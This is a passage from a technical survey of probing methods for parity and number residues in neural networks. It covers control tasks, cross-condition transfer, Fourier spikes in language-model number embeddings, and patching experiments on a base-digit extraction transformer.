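A linear probe fits all 35 labellings equally well on one-hot digits, so the selectivity is zero, as it should be for an untrained representation. An untrained encoder should also score close to zero if it keeps the eight digits in independent directions.

Selectivity can't go above 0.38, because the other labellings overlap with parity. Sixteen of them agree with parity, or with its opposite, on six of the eight digits. A probe that can read only parity gets 75% on these and 50% on the remaining eighteen. In the second row of the table, the probe can read seven labellings perfectly: the three bits, and four majority votes among the bits or their opposites.

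If a trained encoder scored well above zero and a set of untrained encoders did not, training would have organised the states around parity, or around something closely related to it. For example, the network in the second row stores all three bits separately, and each has a selectivity of 0.24, so a researcher interested in parity should also compare its selectivity with that of the other two bits. This comparison would be informative for the Collatz map, because only parity decides which rule applies.

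The same control works in base 10, where the last digit has 126 balanced labellings. In base 3 the last digit does not determine parity, so the random labels should be assigned to the eight residues modulo 8 instead.

### Fitting a probe on some digits and testing it on others

A parity probe can have zero selectivity even when the network has organised its states around parity. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained a network for which this control would have failed. They mainly studied brain activity in monkeys, but they also tested their methods on a small artificial network that read images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and learned to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4.

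Linear probes fitted to the second hidden layer were close to 100% accurate for all 35 balanced labellings of the eight digits, with an average of 96%. Even a perfect parity probe would therefore have a selectivity of only about 0.04, although the network was trained specifically to report parity.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore used a second test. For each labelling, they fitted the probe on three digits from each side and tested it on images of the remaining two. For parity, they might fit it on 1, 3 and 5 against 2, 4 and 6, then test it on 7 and 8. They averaged the results over all sixteen ways to hold out one digit from each side, and call this average *cross-condition generalization performance*. Of the 35 labellings, only parity and magnitude, the two properties the network had learned to report, transferred significantly better than chance.

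The two tests differ because a probe can read arbitrary labellings whenever the eight digits occupy sufficiently independent positions, but transfer requires that changing an even digit into an odd one move the hidden state in roughly the same direction for each pair. This never happens in a one-hot representation. A penalised probe fitted on integers ending in 0 to 5 has no data on the coordinates for 6 and 7, so it gives both a weight of zero and treats them alike. The input-only baseline for the transfer test is therefore exactly 50% on a balanced test set, compared with 100% for an ordinary parity probe on the same digits.

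An untrained encoder should also average about 50%, but a particular one could score higher or lower by chance because it has only eight digit vectors. Bernardi and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly moving the eight clusters of hidden states to random positions and recalculating the score. They warn against using the scores of the 35 labellings as the distribution expected by chance, since the labellings overlap and describe the same set of states. For the same reason, parity ranking first out of 35 in the digit-level control would not give a p-value of 1/35.

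A successful transfer test shows that the network consistently places odd digits on one side and even digits on the other. It does not show that the network could determine the parity of a symbol it had never been trained on, because the network was trained on labelled examples of all eight digits, while the probe was trained on only six. The result would still be useful for a Collatz encoder, since a network that had learned a separate rule for each last digit would have no obvious reason to represent 1, 3, 5 and 7 alike. If parity transferred across digits in the trained encoder but not in untrained ones, a general odd-or-even feature would become the more likely explanation.

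Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in monkeys that switched between two sets of rules without being told which applied. Shortly after an image appeared, a probe on one region of the prefrontal cortex could identify the current set of rules with about 90% accuracy, but transfer to new conditions was at chance. High ordinary accuracy can therefore occur without transfer in real recordings, not only in constructed examples.

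They also report that transfer was significantly worse when the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding was not. This is weak evidence that only transfer is related to behaviour, because the two measures may have declined by similar amounts. Transfer fell by 7 to 11 percentage points and ordinary decoding by 5 to 7, and the uncertainty was about three times as large for ordinary decoding.

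*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tracked, over the course of learning, whether probes trained to distinguish two contexts using one pair of colours could also distinguish them using another. At the start, neurons' preferences in the first colour set were not significantly related to their preferences in the second. By the end, the preferences were correlated (0.37) and the probes transferred between colour sets. Comparing the same neurons before and after learning plays much the same role as comparing a trained encoder with its untrained starting point.

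Probes often transfer only partially. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They fitted linear probes to predict which states would lead to the correct answer, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above an unsuccessful one (0.5 is chance). For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from the probe's own task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. So these probes seem to read both a general signal and something specific to each task. A parity probe whose accuracy fell from 100% on familiar digits to 75% on new ones would call for a similar interpretation.

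### Controls for sequences and positions

When the input is a string of bits, the target is often *running parity*, the parity of the number of ones read so far. *Refit the Probe* shuffled these labels and found that probes stayed at chance. As with random labels for integers, this checks for mistakes in the procedure. Shuffling breaks every connection between the label and the string, so nothing the probe memorises can help it on new strings.

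A stricter control assigns random labels to something that recurs across strings. The simplest choice is position, with all strings sharing one label at position 1, one at position 2, and so on. A transformer usually adds position information to its hidden states, so a probe will probably succeed on this task. Whether this matters depends on the data. If zeros and ones are equally likely, position doesn't help predict running parity. But if each bit has only a 10% chance of being 1, the running parity is even 90% of the time after one bit, 66% after five and 55% after ten. A probe that reads only position would then beat 50%, so the researcher should compare accuracy with the best guess at each position.

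Control labels can also be based on the most recent bits. Three bits form eight possible strings, so the same 35 balanced labellings apply, and the parity of the three bits is one of them. A network that stores its last three inputs in independent directions would support them all. A linear probe on 256 coordinates can fit every labelling of at most 257 points, so this kind of general-purpose memory can cover all 256 strings of eight bits but not the 512 strings of nine. If a probe reads running parity perfectly over all strings of twenty bits, the hidden states can't also support every other labelling of those strings.

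A simple position control for integers applies the same function to a different digit. In base 8, reading the parity of the second-to-last digit requires the same knowledge about symbols as reading the parity of n, but it plays a different part in the arithmetic. In the Collatz experiments, probes scored perfectly on n mod 16 from the raw digits, the random encoder and the trained encoder, so they could also read this second parity from all three. These scores are therefore no evidence that the trained encoder treats the last digit specially.

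Hewitt and Liang also built a control that combines word identity with position. The real task was to find which other word each word depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. On the untrained LSTM, a simple probe was 4.3 points better at the random rules than at the real task. On ELMo's two layers, it was 6.7 and 6.2 points worse. A control task can therefore be easier than the real one, and negative selectivity may just mean that the random rules were easy.

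How researchers split sequence data into training and test sets also matters. Hidden states from the same sequence resemble each other, so a probe trained on some of them may classify the rest by that resemblance. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this by keeping all the states from each question in the same set.

### Does control accuracy depend only on the probe?

Control tasks rest on the idea that a network can't have represented random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2, an early language model, and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a third method that learns 200 artificial tokens to prompt the model itself to give the part of speech.

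| Method | Trained GPT-2: real / random tags | Selectivity | Random weights: real / random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% / 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% / 35.8% | 3.1 |
| MLP | 94.0% / 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% / 45.7% | 2.2 |
| Learned prompt | 94.3% / 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% / 7.7% | 5.5 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. It was lower on random weights than on the trained model, by 13 points for logistic regression and by 67 for the learned prompt. Which method looks best also depends on the check used. The prompt has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests that it learns a lot by itself, but on random weights it is hardly better than always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns little.

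Li and colleagues trust the second result, but a prompt has to work through the network's own layers, so randomising the weights disables the prompting method as well as the representation. The prompt's poor score on a randomised network therefore doesn't show how much prompting could learn by itself in a working one. The evidence against the assumption behind control tasks is more convincing, because it also appears with plain logistic regression.

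The direction of the effect also varies. Random weights made words harder to memorise in GPT-2, but Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM made them easier to memorise than ELMo did. A likely reason is that the LSTM still received trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset every parameter in GPT-2.

A difference in selectivity between two networks or layers can therefore come from accuracy on the real task or on the control task. ELMo's second layer has 5.4 points more selectivity than the first, although its accuracy on real tags is 0.6 points lower, so the whole gain comes from lower control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's interpretation may well be right, but a layer that had only lost some information about word identity could show the same pattern, so researchers should report both accuracies. The same applies to the digit-level control for parity, where an encoder that discarded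 the digits' identities and kept only their parity would gain selectivity without making parity any easier to read.

The comparison with simplified states that Pimentel and colleagues proposed leaves the labels alone. A *control function* c does the simplifying, and the *gain* is the extra information that the full state R carries about the target T:

G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

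For integers, c could return the raw digits if different integers have different hidden states. The digits determine parity, so the true gain is always zero. Researchers can't calculate the true gain directly, so they estimate it by fitting one probe to the digits and another to the hidden states, then subtracting the second probe's average loss from the first's.

In base 3, a linear probe on the digits has a loss of nearly 1 bit because it can do little better than guess. If the network stores parity in its own direction, a linear probe on the states has a loss near zero, so the estimated gain is almost 1 bit. Pimentel and colleagues would treat this gain as an error in the estimate, and Zhu and Rudzicz point out that such errors are small only when both probes come about equally close to the true distribution. For parity, this error is the quantity of interest because it measures how much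 easier the network has made the target for a linear probe. In base 8, both probes have a loss near zero, so the estimated gain is near zero for both the trained and untrained encoders. A control task that assigns random labels to individual integers would instead give parity a selectivity of 0.5 on both encoders.

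## Parity in the number embeddings of language models

A parity probe can succeed on an untrained network when the last digit has its own token. Many language models, including Llama 3, instead give each integer from 0 to 999 a single token with its own learned vector, called its *embedding*. The model looks up one vector for 173, and nothing about the token itself marks the number as odd.

Before training, the embeddings are independent random vectors. Suppose a researcher fits a parity probe to 900 of them and tests it on the other 100. In 1,024 dimensions the probe can fit all 900 labels perfectly, by Cover's result. But the vector for a held-out 173 is unrelated to the 900 vectors that determine the probe's weights, including those for 73, 171 and 175. The held-out vector is equally likely to fall on the "even" or "odd" side of the boundary, so the expected accuracy is 50%. Adding untrained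 layers would not help, because they would only turn one random vector into another. If a probe does much better than 50% on held-out single-token numbers, training must have given the embeddings of odd numbers something in common.

### Fourier spikes

Researchers have often looked for this kind of structure without a probe, by checking whether the embeddings repeat at regular intervals. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, compared the two methods. The *Fourier spectrum* treats the embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N−1) as a sequence and measures how strongly it repeats at each frequency ν:

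F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

The power at ν is the squared length of F_ν, and the period is T = 1/ν. A spike is a peak in power that stands out from the neighbouring frequencies. A spike at period 10 means that part of the embedding repeats every ten integers, as the last digit does, and a spike at period 5 means that part of it repeats every five.

Period 2 corresponds to parity. There the exponential is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the sum subtracts the odd embeddings from the even ones, which gives

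power at period 2 = (N/4) · ‖μ_even − μ_odd‖²

where μ_even and μ_odd are the average embeddings of the two classes. The period-2 power therefore depends only on how far apart the averages are, and not on how widely individual numbers scatter around them.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. They also found them without using a model, when they represented each number by how often it occurs in the training text. The likely cause is that people write round numbers more often than others. A spike in a model's embeddings may therefore reflect only these frequencies.

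### Similar spikes, different probe results

For a controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They fitted linear probes to the 1,000 number embeddings with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the integers into ten groups and tests each group with a probe fitted to the other nine. They report Cohen's kappa as a percentage, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

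Probes on a Transformer reached a kappa of 96 for n mod 2 (98% accuracy) and 85 for n mod 10. Probes on Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of recurrent network, reached 95 and 78. An LSTM had spikes at the same periods, and more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but probes on it stayed at chance for every modulus, as did probes on the raw frequencies.

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, doesn't explain the difference between the LSTM and the Transformer. Fu and colleagues trained the LSTM with AdamW, but a Transformer trained with AdamW still reached 72 for n mod 10, against 85 with a newer optimiser called Muon. Depth doesn't explain it either, since a 4-layer LSTM did no better than a 12-layer one. However, an LSTM scores above chance with residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input as in a Transformer, so recurrent processing alone isn't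 the obstacle.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike in the spectrum is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work. Their argument compares *between-class scatter*, which measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, with *within-class scatter*, which measures how far individual numbers lie from their own class average. The total power at period T and its harmonics, divided by N, equals the between-class scatter summed over all dimensions. The spectrum therefore determines the total distance between the averages, but not whether the numbers within a class are spread out in the same direction.

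To show that a spike is not sufficient, they use the embedding

e(n) = A·r + B·m

where r is n mod T and m is floor(n/T). Both terms lie on a single line. For parity, T is 2 and the class averages are always A apart, so B has no effect on the period-2 power. The following figures are for A = 1 and the integers 0 to 999.

| | B = 0.001 | B = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers lie between | 0 and 0.499 | 0 and 49.9 |
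| Odd numbers lie between | 1 and 1.499 | 1 and 50.9 |
| Power at period 2 | 250 | 250 |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 51% |

Even with B = 0.1, the period-2 power is about 400 times the power at neighbouring frequencies, but a probe can hardly use this spike. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any spike size and any small margin, there are embeddings with such a spike for which no linear classifier beats chance by more than that margin.

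The two terms lie along the same line. If they lay on independent axes, as the project page for *Convergent Evolution* describes, a probe could ignore the B axis and read the residue perfectly. The spike is useless to a probe only when the numbers within each class vary strongly in the same directions that separate the class averages. Fu and colleagues measure this with Fisher's discriminant, the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction. In the table's example, it falls from 12 to 0.0012 as B grows. For the residues modulo 10, the LSTM's discriminant was about a hundred times smaller than the Transformer's.

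A spike is necessary for probes that depend on differences between class averages, which include the ones in these experiments. If the power is zero, the class averages coincide, and logistic regression on balanced classes does best with all its weights at zero. But some other linear boundary might still beat chance. In the XOR problem, for example, the two classes have the same average, yet a line can get three of the four cases right.

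### What the training text contributes

To find out what organises the embeddings, Fu and colleagues retrained the Transformer on altered versions of the text or limited how much of it the model could see at once. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 barely changed. The probe results for n mod 10 changed a great deal:

| Change | Kappa for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
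| Model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Model sees two tokens at a time | 40.3 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

Only the last change reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. It preserved how often each number appeared but removed every association between a number and the text around it. Removing any one of these associations lowered the probe's accuracy but left it above chance, so the model can apparently learn from several of them.

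Parity was more robust than the last digit. Even when the model was trained on text in which no two numbers could interact, and so had no examples of combining them, kappa for n mod 2 was 85.9, or 93% accuracy. The words around a number are therefore enough to separate most odd numbers from even ones, although the experiment does not identify which words matter.

All these figures come from linear probes. Fu and colleagues also fitted an MLP with 64 hidden units and a recursive feature machine, a kernel method that learns which directions in the data matter for the prediction. Whether a nonlinear probe can succeed where a linear one fails depends on how the classes overlap. In the example with B = 0.1, the even numbers lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and most odd numbers lie at exactly the same points, so no probe could separate them. With B = 2 the embedding is simply n, and a sufficiently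 flexible probe could learn the alternating pattern. The theorem covers only linear probes, so it doesn't distinguish these two cases.

### Beyond the lowest bit

A good score for n mod 4 may come from parity alone. A probe that predicts parity perfectly and the second bit at chance is right half the time, for a kappa of 33. The 300-million-parameter Transformer scored 34.9, so its embeddings show little sign of the second bit. For n mod 8, a probe that predicts the two lowest bits perfectly and the third at chance gets a kappa of 43.

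Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight large pretrained models, including these four:

| | n mod 2 | n mod 4 | n mod 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the lower bits, guesses the highest | 0 | 33 | 43 |
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | 64.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

Parity is almost perfectly readable in all of them, but how well the higher bits can be read varies by model. If an embedding stored only the separate decimal digits, a linear probe could get n mod 4 right at most 80% of the time (a kappa of 73), because the second bit is an XOR across the last two digits. Probes on both Llama models exceed this. Their embeddings might give each two-digit ending its own direction, since every ending recurs in about ten numbers. That can't explain DeepSeek-V3's score for n mod 8, because n mod 8 depends on all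 three digits and no three-digit combination recurs. Its embeddings must combine the digits in a more systematic way.

Some scores are far below chance. For n mod 7, GPT-2 XL had a kappa of −12.8, meaning the probe was right about 3% of the time when guessing would give 14%. This is probably because the probe classifies a number by others with similar digits. For 173, these include 172, 174, 163, 183 and 273, none of which has the same remainder modulo 7. But changing the tens or hundreds digit never changes parity, so relying on numbers with similar digits helps a parity probe.

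Fu and colleagues also probed numbers of up to six digits, which these models split into two or three tokens. This is an easier test for parity, although they call it harder because the last token alone does not determine the number. The last token always contains the last digit, and in a Llama model the same three-digit token ends hundreds of different six-digit numbers. A probe could therefore learn the parity of each token separately and succeed on new numbers, even if the embeddings had no useful structure.

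### One circle for each decimal digit

If similar digits do make embeddings similar, models may represent numbers digit by digit even when the input isn't split into digits. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They fitted a separate circular probe to the hidden states for each digit position, using 1,800 of the integers up to 2,000 for fitting and 200 for testing. They counted a number as correct only if every digit was right, and repeated the test for other bases.

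| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 2,000 (the whole number as one digit) | below 1% | below 1% |

The low score in base 2 is compatible with parity being readable, because the probes had to get every binary digit right and a number up to 2,000 has as many as eleven. Probes that read eight digits perfectly and guessed the other three would score 12.5%. The last decimal digit determines parity, so parity must be readable for at least 91% of the numbers in Llama.

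Mistral reads one digit per token, so its last token already shows whether the number is odd. Llama reads each number below 1,000 as a single token, so its result is more informative for those numbers. It splits larger numbers, which were about half of the test numbers, into several tokens.

Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses these circles. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3 they reversed the hidden state along the two directions of one digit's probe. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it modulo 10. Reversing the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The same change to the units digit should also flip the number's parity, since 5 is odd.

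The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the units digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the hundreds. A similar intervention based on a linear representation of the number's size succeeded less than 1% of the time. In roughly half of the cases, the output was close to the intended number, for example with the changed digit off by one. A units digit that misses by one has the same parity as the original digit, so near misses are not evidence about parity.

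These results show that the circles affect the output, but the model probably has other sources of digit information. Levy and Geva suggest that it may have other representations of the number or may have passed some information on before layer 3. The task also only requires copying a number, and a model could use the units circle for that without using it to add.

Llama's addition errors also fit a digit-based representation. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100, which leave the answer's last digit, and therefore its parity, correct.

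### Residues of a sum

A probe for the parity of one addend shows at most that the model kept something from the input. By contrast, neither addend alone carries any information about the parity of the sum. If a is odd, a + b is odd for half of the possible values of b. The sum's parity is the XOR of the two parities, so even a probe that had memorised the parity of every a and b could not get it by adding a separate contribution from each.

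The same is true of the last digit. Suppose the state where the answer begins stores a and b as angles on two circles. The position of their sum depends on products of the coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

A linear probe can't multiply coordinates, so if it reads the last digit of the sum, earlier layers must have combined the two numbers.

Barman and colleagues probed both kinds of residue at the answer position in their two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and measured how often each version added correctly.

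| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Extra numerical training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: a mod 10 | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Probe: b mod 10 | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Probe: (a + b) mod 2 | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| Probe: (a + b) mod 10 | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Correct sums, up to 15 digits (as in training) | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct sums, 16 or 17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Correct sums, 18 or 19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the probes could decode the last digit of each input but hardly anything about the sum. They predicted the sum's parity with 62.5% accuracy, which is well above chance with 3,000 test pairs but below the 75% that a linear boundary could reach using the two inputs' separate parities. The model still answered 94.4% of sums of familiar length correctly. It may calculate the sum's last digit only when it is about to write it, or store it in a form that the probe can't decode. Sums below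 1,000 are single tokens, so the state that produces the answer has to determine the last digit, even if a probe for residues can't find it.

The extra training made the sum much easier to read, but it was designed to have a similar effect. It added features with periods of 10, 100 and other powers of ten to each number's token embeddings, so the input already contained the last digits of a and b. It also rewarded hidden states that predicted properties of the answer, such as its length and carries. Computing the sum's residues still required a nonlinear step, but random layers can sometimes combine two features too. Running the probes on a model with the same number features and untrained layers would show how much of the 100% result for parity required training.

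Addition accuracy on numbers of familiar length rose by only about 3 points, while the accuracy of the probe for the sum's last digit rose from near chance to 84.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the probes used numbers below 1,000 and the addition scores covered much longer ones. Barman and colleagues conclude that better access to numerical information is not enough for a model to extend addition reliably to longer numbers.

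### Organised embeddings and arithmetic

Embeddings can be organised by parity even if the model never uses that organisation for arithmetic. Word2vec, an older method that learns only which words occur near each other, does no arithmetic, yet it reached a kappa of 29.3 for n mod 10 on the same text. A language model might likewise learn that even and odd numbers occur in somewhat different contexts, and use this only to predict text.

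Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that different families of models develop equivalent wave-like number embeddings, which are largely interchangeable. The models could agree because they all discovered the same useful method for arithmetic or because they all learned from similar text, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

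Fu and colleagues removed the influence of text by training Transformers from scratch on addition alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, probes for n mod 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. Each output token in this task is

c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000

so the model has to learn addition modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. When every number and sum was a single token, nothing in the task wrapped around at 1,000, and the probes stayed near chance. One of these runs nevertheless began to answer new sums correctly late in training. Linearly readable parity in the embeddings is therefore not necessary for adding.

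Which residues probes could read also depended on the base of the numbers. Probes could read n mod 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings of models trained on six-digit addition in base 10. In base 15 they could read n mod 3, 5 and 15, and in base 16 they did no better than guessing, even for parity. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 10 and 15 being products of two different primes, which 16 is not. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also cite networks that learn circular features for addition modulo 113, which is prime.

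They also fine-tuned two of their text-trained models on addition. The original, whose embeddings have readable residues, learned much faster than the one trained with random replacement numbers. This fits the idea that organised embeddings help with arithmetic, but random replacement also removed whatever else the model could have learned from the text about numbers, such as their order and approximate size. To isolate the effect of parity, researchers would have to remove only the parity direction from the original model's embeddings and compare how quickly it learns to add with and without it.

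## Readable steps that the output does not use: base-digit extraction

A value can be easy to read at one position in a network even though the network does not use it from there to produce the answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) reports a clear case in transformers trained to find one digit of a number in a chosen base, a task that includes low-order residue bits as a special case. Linear probes recovered the intermediate values of the obvious algorithm, but interventions showed that the output did not depend on those values at a position where the probes had found them.

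### The task and the obvious algorithm

Each prompt gives a whole number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 at the right. The network has to output the digit of N at that position, as a two-digit decimal number:

digit = floor(N / B^D) mod B

When B = 2, this is the (D + 1)th bit from the right. The table shows one binary prompt and the paper's example, 255 in base 16, where both digits equal 15.

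| N | B | D | B^D | floor(N / B^D) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 01 |
| 255 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 255 | 15 |
| 255 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 255 | 16 | 2 | 256 | 0 | 00 |

N runs from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The network receives N as decimal digits, so every bit of N above the lowest depends on more than one input digit.

Darade and Thorat trained three main networks with different seeds, each with ten layers and hidden states of 384 numbers. Each test set combined 100 values of N with 5 bases. The network had seen each value and each base in training, but none of these pairs. It got 99.83% of the answers exactly right.

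### Why the staged algorithm looked plausible

The formula can be computed in four stages: raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder modulo B. Darade and Thorat fitted linear regressions to predict the value after each stage from the hidden states at each position and layer. For comparison, they fitted the same regressions to the raw numbers N, B and D.

| Value | R² from hidden states | R² from raw N, B and D |
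|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D, exact or rounded down | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results alone could reasonably suggest that the network works through the four stages. B^D was readable early at the position of D, the first place where all three numbers are available, since D comes after N and B in the test prompts. The quotients became more readable there in later layers, and the answer became readable late, at the output positions. The formula needs the values in this order. The low scores in the last column also show that the values are not just weighted sums of the inputs.

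However, some of these values were already highly readable from the untrained networks. Darade and Thorat measured the effect of training as the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

Δ = 100 × max(0, (R²_trained − R²_untrained) / (1 − R²_untrained))

For example, if training raises R² from 0.90 to 0.96, Δ is 60. When training makes a value harder to read, Δ is zero, so the measure can't distinguish a loss from no change.

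R² can also be high even when the predicted quotients are not exact. When D is 0, the quotient is N itself, which can be as large as 999, and at higher positions it is usually much smaller. Over all valid prompts, a rule that outputs N when D is 0 and 22 otherwise has an R² of about 0.97 without doing any division. An R² of 0.96 would leave a typical error of about 50, but the last stage needs the exact whole number, since in binary a quotient of 21 gives the digit 1 and a quotient of 20 gives 0.

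The perfect score for B^D may partly reflect memorisation, as with the number pairs of Barman and colleagues. The validation and test prompts contain at most ten bases, and so fewer than 60 combinations of B and D. The random split puts the same combinations in both the fitting and scoring data. Holding out whole bases would be a stricter test.

A better probe score also would not show which direction in the hidden states the network uses, if it uses any. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that equally accurate probes can use different directions.

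### Blocking what the output reads

*Attention ablation* blocks the connection between two positions, whereas erasure changes the hidden states directly. Each attention step compares a position's query vector with the key vector of every position it can attend to. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted sum of their value vectors. To block a connection, researchers set its score to a large negative number, here −10^9. Its weight becomes zero, and the other weights increase so that the total is still 1.

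Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from attending to D, starting with the first layer and adding deeper ones, then repeated the test from the last layer backwards. The early layers mattered most. In a five-layer version of the network, which showed the same overall pattern, blocking the first two layers cut accuracy from 99.89% to 64.46%, compared with about a third for a network that always answered 00.

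The output must get some information from this position, because D appears nowhere else in the prompt. The ablation shows that the output gets much of that information early, but not whether it includes only the value of D or also B^D and the quotients.

### Replacing what the output reads

Patching can distinguish these possibilities by replacing part of the network's internal state on one prompt (the source) with the same part of its state on another (the donor).

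At every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced only the key and value vectors that the output positions receive from the position of D. Their donors differed from the source in only one of the three numbers and always had a different correct answer. Suppose the source is the binary prompt from the first table, with N = 173, B = 2 and D = 3. Its rounded-down quotient is 21 and its answer is 1. The first three columns below give possible donors for this source, and the last gives the paper's results over its test prompts.

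| Donor | Donor's rounded quotient | Donor's answer | Patched answers that matched the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D changed to 1 | 86 | 0 | 99.84% |
| N changed to 165 | 20 | 0 | none |
| B changed to 3 | 6 | 0 | none |

The 99.84% mainly confirms that the patching works. In the test prompts, D is the last token before the answer, and earlier positions cannot attend to it, so two prompts that differ only in D have identical hidden states at every earlier position. Once the output receives the donor's vectors from D at all layers, it has almost the same information as in the donor's own run. It should then give the donor's answer about as often as the network is normally right, which is 99.83% of the time.

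In the other two rows, the network always kept the source's answer of 1. If the output had taken the quotient from the position of D, a donor with N = 165 would have supplied 20 instead of 21 and changed the answer to 0. If the output had taken B^D from there, a donor with B = 3 would have supplied 27 instead of 8. The network would then have divided 173 by 27, rounded down to 6 and again answered 0. The output therefore uses neither B^D nor the quotients from this position, although probes can read both there. It uses information about D that doesn't depend on N or B.

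Darade and Thorat also patched one early layer at a time. In the five-layer network, replacing the vectors at layer 1 alone (counting from 0) produced the donor's answer for 63.43% of the pairs that differed in D and the source's answer for 21.42%. The other 15% matched neither, probably because the output received conflicting information about D from different layers.

### Tracing the routes to the output

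To find out how N, B and D reach the output, Darade and Thorat searched backwards for a small set of connections sufficient for the task. Starting from the two output positions, they blocked one incoming connection at a time, first at layer 0, then at layers 0 and 1, and so on. They kept a connection if accuracy first fell by more than 2 percentage points, and extended it to deeper layers while further falls were large enough. They then repeated the search for each position they had kept. Finally, they froze the resulting circuit and tested it on new prompts with the unselected connections blocked.

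The three networks shared 17 of the 55 possible connections between pairs of positions. Information about N, B and D travelled to the output positions along mostly separate routes and came together late. In contrast, the staged algorithm would first combine B and D to form B^D, then combine the result with N.

Darade and Thorat describe the circuit as sufficient, but not necessarily the smallest or the only one. The search can also miss backups because, when two connections carry the same information, it may discard both.

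*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four results that together are strong evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Darade and Thorat ran tests of all four kinds, and the results are consistent about how D reaches the output. This makes their conclusion much stronger than a single ablation would. But the tests all concern what arrives at the output positions, not what happens there.

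### What the network might still compute

The output positions receive N, B and D and can combine them over several layers. The network could calculate B^D, divide, round down and take the remainder at those positions, and the patching results would be the same. Darade and Thorat claim that the routes they identified do not carry the formula's intermediate values to the output. They say that they did not take apart the computation at the output positions and do not claim that the network never uses the formula.

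The network could also use another exact formula, such as

digit = floor((N mod B^(D+1)) / B^D)

For the fourth bit of 173, this method takes the remainder modulo 16, which is 13, then divides by 8 and rounds down to get 1. None of the four probed values is 13. A network that worked this way would be doing proper arithmetic, but probes for the quotient would test for the wrong intermediate value.

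It is unclear why the quotients are readable at the position of D if nothing uses them there. Some of this readability was present before training. Darade and Thorat also suggest that it may be a side effect of weight sharing. Each layer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that learn to combine N, B and D at the output positions may produce similar values at D, where the same inputs are available. If so, the network may perform roughly the calculation the probes found, but at the output positions instead of at D. Researchers could test this by patching the output positions between two layers, replacing only the direction that encodes the quotient, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

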